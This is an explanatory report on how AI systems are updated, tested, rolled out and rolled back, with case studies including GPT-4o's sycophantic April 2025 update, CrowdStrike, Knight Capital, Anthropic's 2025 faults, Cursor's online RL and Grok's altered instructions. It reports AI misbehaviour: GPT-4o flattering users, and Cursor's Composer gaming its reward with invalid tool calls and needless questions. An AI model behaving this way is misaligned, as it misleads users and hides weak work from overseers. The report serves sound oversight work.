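In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. Updates that needed labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when experts labelled cases regardless of whether the versions agreed. The method can also spread a single error allowance over an unlimited series of updates, which limits bio-creep. But it must be applied to each slice as well as overall, since all eight disagreements might concern the same kind of patient. It also doesn't work for chatbot answers that people judge for quality, because two versions of a chatbot rarely write the same reply and nobody can list the correct ones.

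### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had all the usual evidence when it approved the April update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. By then it had released five major updates to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, aimed at improving its personality and helpfulness. The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations, and fresher data.

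One of these changes affected how OpenAI rewarded the model in training. A set of reward signals scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases the memory feature made the flattery worse, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

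The tests on fixed questions generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy, the technical name for this flattery. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception were mainly used to track progress over time.

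The trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. These measures overlapped with what the company had trained the model to increase. If users liked being flattered, a larger trial would only have measured their approval more precisely. The update would probably also have passed a test like BRIDGE, because the gain in ratings may well have been real.

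The expert testers came closest to finding the fault. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told the testers to look for it, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some testers still sensed something was wrong, but OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial had liked it.

OpenAI's decision to release the update despite its testers' doubts was harder to make than it looks in hindsight. The company doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well. Their doubts were weak evidence if they objected to every second release, but if they rarely objected, the company should have stopped and investigated. A developer could record testers' objections and what happened after each release, to help it judge how much weight to give the next objection.

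OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The withdrawal took about a day because OpenAI was trying to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had also said too little. Its first public explanation, published on 29 April, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, published on 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

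### What OpenAI promised and what it did later

In the two accounts, OpenAI promised changes to its tests, its rules for approving a launch, and what it tells users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* provide some evidence of whether it kept these promises.

| Promise in April or May 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Announce updates to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones | On 22 January 2026, OpenAI announced a small change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant |
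| Explain known limitations when announcing such updates | The January entry describes the expected improvement and mentions no limitations |
| Give users more control over ChatGPT's personality | The same entry describes a menu for choosing style, tone, warmth and use of emoji |
| Add tests for sycophancy, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when other measures look good | Release notes list what OpenAI launched, so they wouldn't show a version it had blocked |
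| Sometimes offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback | The January entry doesn't mention one |

In January, OpenAI announced a change in tone that it might once have left out. That is an improvement on April 2025, but it is only one entry, and a list of announced changes can't show whether the company also made some without announcing them.

OpenAI has also become more careful about withdrawing old models, at least in one case. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the new model replaced GPT-4o and several others in ChatGPT as soon as each user received it. Chief executive Sam Altman then said the company would restore the old models for some users, and admitted that the launch had been "more bumpy than we hoped for". OpenAI had announced the change, so there was no notice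 lag, but users had no time to prepare. OpenAI later gave 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch is its most important one for safety and the hardest for outsiders to check. For each update, OpenAI could publish which behaviour tests it ran, whether any expert tester objected, and how it resolved the objection. This would reveal little about how it trains its models.

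### What an acceptance test cannot establish

An acceptance test covers only the behaviour someone chose to measure. After April 2025, OpenAI set out to add tests for sycophancy, which should help catch another sycophantic model but not a fault nobody has thought of. The company also said it had not given much attention to people who use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, although flattery can do them particular harm. Letting testers explore freely, and delay a launch while someone investigates their doubts, is a reasonable protection against such gaps, though testers will still miss things, as OpenAI's partly did.

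A good score also doesn't show that the overseers are ready for the new version. In Sunaryono's clinical tasks, the accepted updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 in every 1,000. About 91 of the additional flags were correct and 197 were false alarms. The scoring formula treats four false alarms as cancelling one correct flag, so the updates passed comfortably. A ward that adopted one would have nearly four times as many flags to deal with. Nurses who had learned to treat a flag as rare and serious might start to ignore flags after so many false alarms, and patients would then lose much of the benefit that the test had measured.

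Developers can measure part of this adjustment with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. But comparing the two versions can't show whether the night nurse has heard about the update or knows what to do with 386 flags. To find out, the hospital has to brief its staff and watch them practise with the new version.

Unless the update repairs a dangerous fault, the hospital can usually keep the old model running until every nurse has practised with the new one.

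## Staged rollout and rollback

Even months of testing a new version on stored cases can miss faults that appear only in use. Many software companies therefore release a change to a small share of users or sites first and widen the release step by step, which is called a staged rollout. If the change turns out badly, they roll back to the previous version. Both practices limit the damage, but neither requires anyone to tell the overseers, some of whom will be working with the new version from the first day.

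### How a staged rollout works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to the method, calls the part of a service that receives the change the canary, after the birds that miners used to detect gas. The rest of the service is the control. A rollout repeats three steps:

1. Send a small share of live traffic to the new version and the rest to the old one.
2. Compare the two on a few measures, such as the share of requests that fail and the time each answer takes.
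3. Widen the release if the results are similar. If the canary does clearly worse, pause and roll back, or call an engineer.

The engineers have to look at each version separately. In Google's example, a new version receives 5% of the traffic and fails on 20% of those requests. The overall failure rate is then only 1%, which engineers could easily miss. Google also advises against replacing the whole system and comparing its behaviour before and after, since something else may have changed in between.

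The canary must also resemble normal use. A release at a quiet hour won't reveal a fault that appears only under heavy load, and a few dozen requests won't cover everything users do. Google recommends tracking perhaps a dozen measures at most and running one canary at a time so that the effects of different changes don't mix.

These measures suit a web service, where a failed request usually produces an error code. When a sepsis system fails to flag a patient who has sepsis, there is no error code, and the supplier learns of the miss only if a doctor later diagnoses the sepsis and somebody checks what the system had shown. That could take days, so a staged rollout could finish before anyone discovered the system's first mistakes.

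### How many cases it takes to find a fault

If a fault affects a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* cases is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects a fraction p of cases, the chance that *n* cases all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault, that chance must fall to 0.05, which takes about 3/p cases. A fault that affects 1 case in 100 needs about 300 cases, and one that affects 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000.

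Suppose the sepsis system handles 10,000 cases a day across all its hospitals. The table gives the time needed for a 95% chance that a fault appears at least once.

| How often the fault occurs | 1% of cases on the new version | 10% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 days | 7 hours | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 days | 30 days | 3 days |

Few suppliers would hold a release at 1% for 300 days. If this release spends a day at 1% and a day at 10%, the new version handles 1,100 cases before the full release. A fault that affects 1 case in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in those cases, so most such faults would first appear after every hospital had the new version.

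Even these figures are optimistic, because they count a fault as found once it appears. If staff recognise only one occurrence in five, the 300 days become 1,500, or about four years. A fault that the old version also has, but less often, is even harder to spot. Suppose the old version gets 2% of cases wrong and the new one 3%. In a day at the 1% stage, the new version would handle 100 cases and make three mistakes on average. The old version would make three or more mistakes in 100 cases about a third of the time by chance, so one day's results couldn't show which was worse.

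Staging mainly helps by limiting the harm between the first sign of trouble and the rollback. If a fault affects 1 case in 100, and the system handles 2,500 cases in the six hours the supplier needs to withdraw a release, about 25 more cases will go wrong after a full release. At the 1% stage, the new version handles only 25 cases in that time, and probably none go wrong. Staging is therefore most useful against common, obvious faults, and mostly delays the discovery of rare ones.

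A supplier can look for rare faults faster by running the new version on every case without showing anyone its answers, which would give it 30,000 cases in three days. Experts would still have to find the mistakes, perhaps by examining only the cases where the two versions disagree. The supplier also can't learn from this silent trial how nurses will react to the new version, since they never see its answers.

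### Cases handled before anyone is briefed

Suppose the supplier holds the new version at 1% for a day and at 10% for a day, then runs it everywhere for three days before emailing the hospitals. If 4% of its outputs differ from what the old version would have given, the numbers are:

| Stage | Cases on the new version | Cases with a different output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for one day | 100 | 4 |
| 10% for one day | 1,000 | 40 |
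| Everyone for three days | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| Total before the email | 31,100 | 1,244 |

Some of the 1,244 different outputs may be improvements, but in every case a nurse judged the output by what she had learned from the old version. Nearly all of these cases fall in the last three days, so an email just before the full release would have cut them to 44 without delaying the rollout. Staging gives a supplier a convenient time to brief people, but a supplier that treats the early stages as an engineering matter will probably not use it.

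Rolling back would not correct those cases either. The next patient would get the old version, but a doctor may already have sent someone home because no alarm sounded. The supplier should record which version produced each output, so a hospital can find the affected patients and check on them. Without that record, a hospital might have to recheck all 50,000 cases from those five days.

### Different versions at different sites

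During a staged rollout, overseers may be supervising two versions of what looks like one system. How much this confuses them depends on how the supplier divides requests between the versions. If the supplier assigns each request at random, a nurse may get the old version for one patient and the new version for the next. If the supplier assigns each user a version, two nurses on the same ward may see different results for the same patient, and each may suspect the other of a mistake.

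Assigning whole hospitals is easier on the staff, because everyone on a ward has the same version and the supplier can brief them before their hospital gets the update. A nurse who also works at another hospital would still need to know which version each one has. But the comparison between versions is less reliable, because one hospital may treat older or sicker patients than the rest. That loss is probably worth accepting for a system that people must supervise closely, and the supplier can reduce it by choosing several hospitals of different kinds.

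The Australian government's standard, issued by the Digital Transformation Agency, requires agencies to phase in new versions of AI systems and suggests splitting either traffic or users. Each agency can choose between the two methods, even though they affect the people supervising the system quite differently.

Customers may not know that a rollout is under way. *Implementing technology change*, a review by the FCA, the British financial regulator, found that most of the firms it studied did not track their suppliers' changes. The firms complained that suppliers often didn't tell them about changes. A bank in that position could spend days looking for a fault in its own systems when the cause was that the supplier had moved it to the next stage of a release.

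### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software, which it calls a sensor, that watches for attacks on customers' computers. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so a fault there can crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released updates to the sensor's rules for spotting attacks without these stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes these rules as configuration data, "not code", and explains that they let the company respond quickly to new threats.

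At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released two new rules for Windows computers, and one of them caused crashes. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch that had been in the sensor since February. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Every earlier rule had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor had never needed to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input, went past the end of its data, and crashed Windows.

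Several kinds of test had failed to catch the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases accepted any value for the last input, as did the rules that CrowdStrike had released in March and April without trouble. The program that checked new rules before release wrongly assumed that the sensor supplied 21 inputs. CrowdStrike relied on that program, the earlier tests and the record of successful releases when it sent out the new rules.

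A staged rollout would almost certainly have caught this fault. A computer with the new rules crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a particular routine notification, so *p* was close to 1 and a handful of machines would have been enough to reveal the problem. CrowdStrike had good reason to hurry, since a rule that arrives a week late may be no use against a new attack. But it could have tested the rules on its own staff's computers for an hour and still released them the same morning.

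CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but somebody still had to repair those that had crashed. It took until 29 July, ten days later, for about 99% of the Windows sensors to come back online.

Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind had little protection, because that choice applied only to the program. If their older version dated from February or later, they received the new rules along with everyone else. CrowdStrike has since begun staging its rules too, waiting at each stage to collect data. It also lets customers choose when and where to install them, and publishes release notes that customers can subscribe to.

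### Knight Capital's missed server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker whose automated order router handled 1% or more of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 the router sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

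Knight was preparing for a new trading programme that opened at the New York Stock Exchange that day. From 27 July its technicians installed new code on the router's eight servers, a few at a time. They missed one server, and nobody noticed, because Knight didn't require a second technician to check.

The eighth server still had a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. It was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that kept count and had not retested Power Peg. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders with that signal reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and could not detect when to stop. The router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

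Knight had installed the code in stages, but the orders that would use it did not begin until 1 August, by which time the technicians thought they had finished. This made it a staged rollout only in a limited sense, because the earlier stages could show that the new code did not disturb ordinary trading, but not what the servers would do with the new kind of order. A developer that loads a new AI feature onto a few servers without switching it on for anyone learns similarly little about how it will behave.

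An internal system began sending Knight's staff warning emails at about 8:01 that morning, which gave them nearly an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30. The 97 emails named the router and mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts. Nobody was responsible for reading them, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

The rollback made things worse. The staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers went back to their old code, which included Power Peg, and orders kept arriving with the signal that switched it on, so Knight now had eight faulty servers instead of one.

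Rolling back is safe only if the old version can handle what it will now receive. Knight Capital's old code had worked for years, until the orders sent to it changed. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by restoring an old model but keeping a system prompt written for the new one. To avoid this, the developer should practise the rollback before release, with the live prompts, filters and connected tools.

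Disconnecting the router would have been safer than rolling it back, but Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticized Knight for responding to earlier mistakes by preventing the same fault from recurring without asking what else might go wrong. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under a rule on how brokers control their access to markets (SEC, 2013).

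### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

CrowdStrike and Knight both knew within minutes that something was badly wrong. The faults that degraded Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 were much harder to see. Anthropic normally tests changes and tries them on small canary groups first, but three faults still reached users:

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Corrected from 4 September; complete on all platforms by 18 September |
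| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | Rolled back on 2 September |
| An update exposed a compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, and possibly other models, sometimes picked the wrong words | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The share of requests affected can understate the share of people affected. The routing fault affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Each additional request raises a person's chance of meeting the fault. By the detection formula, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had about a 30% chance of meeting it even at the initial rate of 0.8%.

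A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so the requests weren't independent. In late August, some users therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. Customers who reached the model through other companies' platforms were much less affected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

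Anthropic gives several reasons why it took so long to find the faults. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints rose on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them to a seemingly routine change that day in how it spread traffic between servers.

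The traffic change also shows a weakness of staged rollouts. It made an existing fault far more common, so engineers who judged the change by itself could have found nothing wrong with it. Similarly, an earlier workaround had accidentally hidden the compiler fault until Anthropic, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, removed the workaround.

On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault began, Anthropic announced on its status page that it had identified the causes (*Model output quality*, 2025). It couldn't have told customers about the fault in early August because it didn't know about it. It could have told them it was changing its servers, but they would have struggled to use that information. More sensitive tests would have helped more, and Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

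### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic had a comparable problem in the spring of 2026, when three changes made Claude Code worse: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that made the assistant forgetful, and an instruction to keep its replies short. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

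Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the forgetfulness fault. Many of the staff were using a different build from the one customers had. Companies often start a rollout with their own employees, but they learn little if those employees aren't using the version that will be released. Two unrelated experiments also hid the fault during the investigation, and one of them hid it even when engineers tested the public version.

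Stella Laurenzo, a user outside the company, found evidence of the decline in her own records. According to InfoQ (2026), she analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool uses. She found that the assistant had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account did not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms matched closely. A customer with detailed logs can therefore notice a change that the developer's tests miss, although few hospitals would have the time or skill to do the same analysis.

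Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for any change that might make the assistant less capable, and said more of its staff would use the public build. These measures should help catch faults like the one that made the assistant forgetful, if someone measures the relevant behaviour during the waiting period.

### Whether outside approval boards reduce failures

If canary releases miss faults, a company might require a review board to approve its changes. Many companies have such a board, usually made up of managers and specialists from outside the team proposing the change. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, advises against relying on one. Its *Streamlining change approval* reports that approval by outside boards or senior managers was associated with slower delivery. DORA found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes.

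According to DORA, waiting for approval encourages teams to save up their changes and release them together. A large release is more likely to go wrong, and its faults are harder to trace. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change, with automated tests before release and close monitoring afterwards.

Earlier results were similar. Nicole Forsgren, Gene Kim and Jez Humble analyzed survey data from 2014 to 2017 and found that outside approval was correlated with slower releases and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed. Octopus Deploy, a company that sells deployment software, quotes their analysis in its blog post *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*.

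These are correlations, and one likely bias would make the boards look less effective than they are. Octopus Deploy notes that some companies set up a board after a series of failed releases. If companies with fragile systems are more likely to have boards, a board could prevent some failures and still appear to make no difference.

The FCA's review used firms' own records of more than a million changes in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Firms send boards the riskiest changes, so the higher incident rate doesn't show that the boards were useless. The approval rate is also ambiguous, since a team that expects hard questions may fix its proposal beforehand, but a board that never rejects anything is hard to count as a safeguard.

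Like DORA, the FCA found that firms making smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems. But firms that did more of their development in the style DORA favours, with developers and operators working closely together, had a slightly higher failure rate. The sample of 23 firms was too small to be conclusive. *The New Change Management*, by the market research company Forrester, found no link between sending every change to a board and having fewer failures, but a strong link between effective change management and keeping services available. Overall, the evidence is against sending every change to a board, but it is much weaker against sending only a few dangerous ones.

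The finding probably doesn't carry over to a sepsis system. The surveys covered failures that somebody noticed, and a low rate of those is weak evidence of safety when most failures go unnoticed. By the surveys' standard, Anthropic's routing change of 5 August would have looked successful for weeks, and an AI system that misses more sick patients might look successful for years.

The harm from a mistake also differs. If an online shop breaks for ten minutes, the company can roll back and most customers will return. Quick recovery helps much less when a patient has already been treated too late. A hospital might reasonably accept a two-week delay to every optional update in return for a small reduction in missed cases, although DORA's surveys counted that delay as poor performance.

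DORA's point about large releases probably carries over, since a supplier that changes one thing at a time can trace a fault more easily. But overseers may need changes grouped together, because nurses can't take a new course every week and would rather learn about several changes at once. A supplier could test small changes one after another in silent trials, then wait for a date the hospital has agreed to before switching on the ones that affect nurses.

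DORA still gives boards a role in notifying and coordinating teams, because boards are good at spreading news of a change even when they don't understand its details. A hospital's board may be unable to judge whether a retrained model is sound, but it can easily find out whether the night nurses have been trained on it and refuse the update until they have.

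## Continuous updates and changes outside the model

If a supplier updates an AI system every few months, a hospital's board can check that the night nurses have trained on each update. The board could not keep up with a model that changed several times a day, as some coding assistants already can. A check triggered by new releases can also miss changes outside the model, such as an edit to a chatbot's instructions or an upgrade to the scanner that supplies an AI system's images. These changes may alter the system's behavior without a release for anyone to train on.

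### Retraining a model on its users' reactions

Cursor makes a code editor with AI built in. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and shows a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained this model in 2025 on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, which gave the company plenty of data.

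The "RL" in the title is reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each of the model's actions a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring actions more likely. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer will accept a suggestion, the average reward for showing it is:

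0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25, so training pushes the model to show nothing unless the suggestion has more than a one-in-four chance of success.

To work out how to adjust the model, Cursor uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

Here θ is the model's weights, J is the average reward, and R is the reward for making suggestion *a* when the user's code is in state *s*. π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and E is the average over suggestions from the model with its current weights. Once Cursor has adjusted the weights, it needs fresh suggestions from the new version, which it gets by serving that version to users. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. A release is therefore part of the training, and a two-week wait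 for approval would halt the training.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they presumably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones. But a missing suggestion now meant something slightly different, because the new version withheld weak guesses that the old one would have shown.

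In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Collect billions of tokens, which are short pieces of text, from users' sessions with the current version.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards.
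3. Adjust the model's weights.
4. Run the new version through sets of tests to check that it has not become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, serve the new version to users.

Cursor can release a new version "as often as every five hours" to people who use Auto, a setting that chooses the model for them. In a trial on live users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these small gains.

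The fourth step is an automated change gate that covers only what the tests measure. When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026, it said existing benchmarks did not adequately capture communication style or how much effort the model puts into a task. Both could drift between versions without any test failing, though a programmer would probably notice.

### Faults that the rewards taught

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer earned better scores without doing better work. In the first, Cursor discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, for example when trying to open a file, so an invalid call could never earn a bad score. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

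The other, subtler fault was that part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward offset this incentive to avoid editing, and the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the problem in its monitoring and changed the reward. Until then, a programmer might have taken the extra questions as a sign that her request was unclear.

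Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to use successfully on real users than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. With real users, they write, each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument is good when the trick annoys people, but much weaker when they like the result, as they did when ChatGPT began flattering them in April 2025.

### More versions than a nurse can learn

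If the supplier of the sepsis system adopted Cursor's fastest schedule, it would produce about 34 versions a week. The hospital's AI supervisor, who took 55 hours to open the email about the update, would by then be 11 versions behind. By the time the nurses finished training the following Monday, the system would have changed about 30 times since the version they were studying.

A nurse on a 12-hour shift would work with three or four versions. She might have time to read a paragraph about each one, but not to practise. If she saw 20 patients, she would see at most about eight with any one version, too few to learn where it goes wrong. Much of her experience would carry over, because each version would closely resemble the one before. But small differences add up, and after a month she could be relying on habits she formed with a system about 140 versions old.

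Frequent releases also make it more likely that a fault will get past testing. If 1 release in 100 contained a harmful fault that the tests missed, a supplier releasing 34 versions a week would have about a 29% chance of releasing at least one such fault each week. The supplier could replace the faulty version within hours, but only if somebody noticed the fault.

The method might not work on a hospital ward. Composer's users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, so Cursor can train each version on reactions to that version or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. If doctors took three days to confirm whether a patient had sepsis, the supplier would be training on data from a version 14 releases old.

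Cursor is also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations. If a hospital supplier did the same, each hospital would have a different model, and a briefing written for one might be wrong for another.

### The edits to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's behavior can change just as quickly without retraining. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users who tag it in posts on the social network X. In May 2025, it began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, a widely disputed claim, to conversations on unrelated subjects.

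xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reprinted, blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but somebody had got around it, and the company did not explain who or how. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had reversed the change by the time it explained it on 15 May. The statement gives no end time, so the length of the incident is unknown.

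xAI promised three controls. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that anyone could inspect changes, add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot had accidentally added discarded instructions to those the model received at about 11 p.m. on 7 July. xAI saw the bad replies the next morning and tested the instructions to find which were responsible. Among them was a harmless-looking instruction to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, which had led it to go along with extremist posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

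xAI did not report that anyone had bypassed a review this time. It removed the old code, rebuilt the system around it and promised to publish the new prompt. Its full explanation came late on Friday 11 July, four days after the change.

The old instructions may not be the whole explanation. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had edited Grok's published prompt over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Tests support xAI's account, but xAI ran them itself.

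The controls xAI promised in May helped only partly. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could see the edit made that July weekend. But a published prompt doesn't show what other code adds before the text reaches the model. If the monitoring team was working by July, it took until the following afternoon to stop a fault that began at 11 p.m.

The gate would work better at the point where the complete instructions reach the model. A program there could compare them with the last version a reviewer approved and block anything that differs. This would probably have stopped both incidents, because it would catch extra text whether it came from an employee or from forgotten code. Someone would still have to judge whether an approved instruction was good.

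### What a fixed model name guarantees

A customer's software requests a hosted model by name. Some names refer to one fixed version, or snapshot, and a customer that uses such a name has pinned the version. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer snapshot at any time without the customer changing anything.

OpenAI's alias chat-latest gives customers the model that ChatGPT currently uses. *Chat Latest* says that OpenAI will regularly update the snapshot behind the alias. According to the *Changelog*, OpenAI introduced the alias on 28 May 2026 and pointed it to new snapshots on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The entries for these three updates don't describe how the model's behaviour changed, and in them OpenAI recommends other models for production use. Willison (2025), in *27th March 2025*, noted that the release notes for an earlier significant update to GPT-4o, which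 customers could reach through an older alias, were "limited to a single tweet".

It can be hard to tell an alias from a pinned name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest snapshot of that version. The company changed its naming system between the two models, and a hospital supervisor who saw only the names would have no reason to suspect the change. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* told customers that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

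Pinning a model also leaves parts of the system free to change. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model's name, but it may change the routing, the safety filters and the software that selects each word. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour and are the most likely cause when a pinned model starts behaving unexpectedly.

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it fixed a fault in how its system encoded images for them, which had made both models worse at understanding images. The models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. Even a repair that improved performance could therefore invalidate a customer's tests. The changelog entry is dated the day of the fix, so customers had no time to prepare.

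### How long a pinned version lasts

Pinning lets the customer decide when to change models. A hospital can test the replacement and train its nurses before switching, but it must switch before the provider retires the old version, because requests to that version will then fail.

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice of retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
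| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generators | 3 months |
| OpenAI, preview models | Can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |

OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal compliance. Its dates for GPT-5 follow the policy: it gave notice on 11 June 2026 of a shutdown on 11 December. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and gave no reason in its list of retirements. By 30 October a customer had complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the company was retiring them without the required notice.

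Anthropic now gives customers less notice before it retires a model. According to its *Model deprecations*, customers had about six months to leave Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but every notice issued since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days. Anthropic does commit to keeping its newest models available for at least a year after release, so a customer that adopts one early can plan further ahead.

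Sixty days may be tight for a hospital. One that spends eight weeks testing the replacement on its own patients' records has four days left to train its nurses. A hospital that buys the model through another company may have even less time. Cloud platforms that run Anthropic's models set their own retirement dates, and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* provides for a first notice only 14 days before retirement.

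These periods apply only when a version is retired. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a minimum notice in these policies for changing the servers or filters around a version that remains available. A provider could reasonably refuse to announce every server change, since there may be many and most affect nobody. It could more easily promise to announce any change that alters the answers to a fixed set of test questions by more than a stated amount.

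### A software upgrade on mammography machines

An AI system can also change because of equipment that its supplier doesn't control. Researchers in Scotland tested a commercial AI reader for breast screening on three years of past mammograms.

The AI gives each woman's mammograms a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. Nobody had evaluated it on the model of mammography machine that this screening service used. At the supplier's standard threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of 55,916 women, compared with the 5.0% that the service actually recalled.

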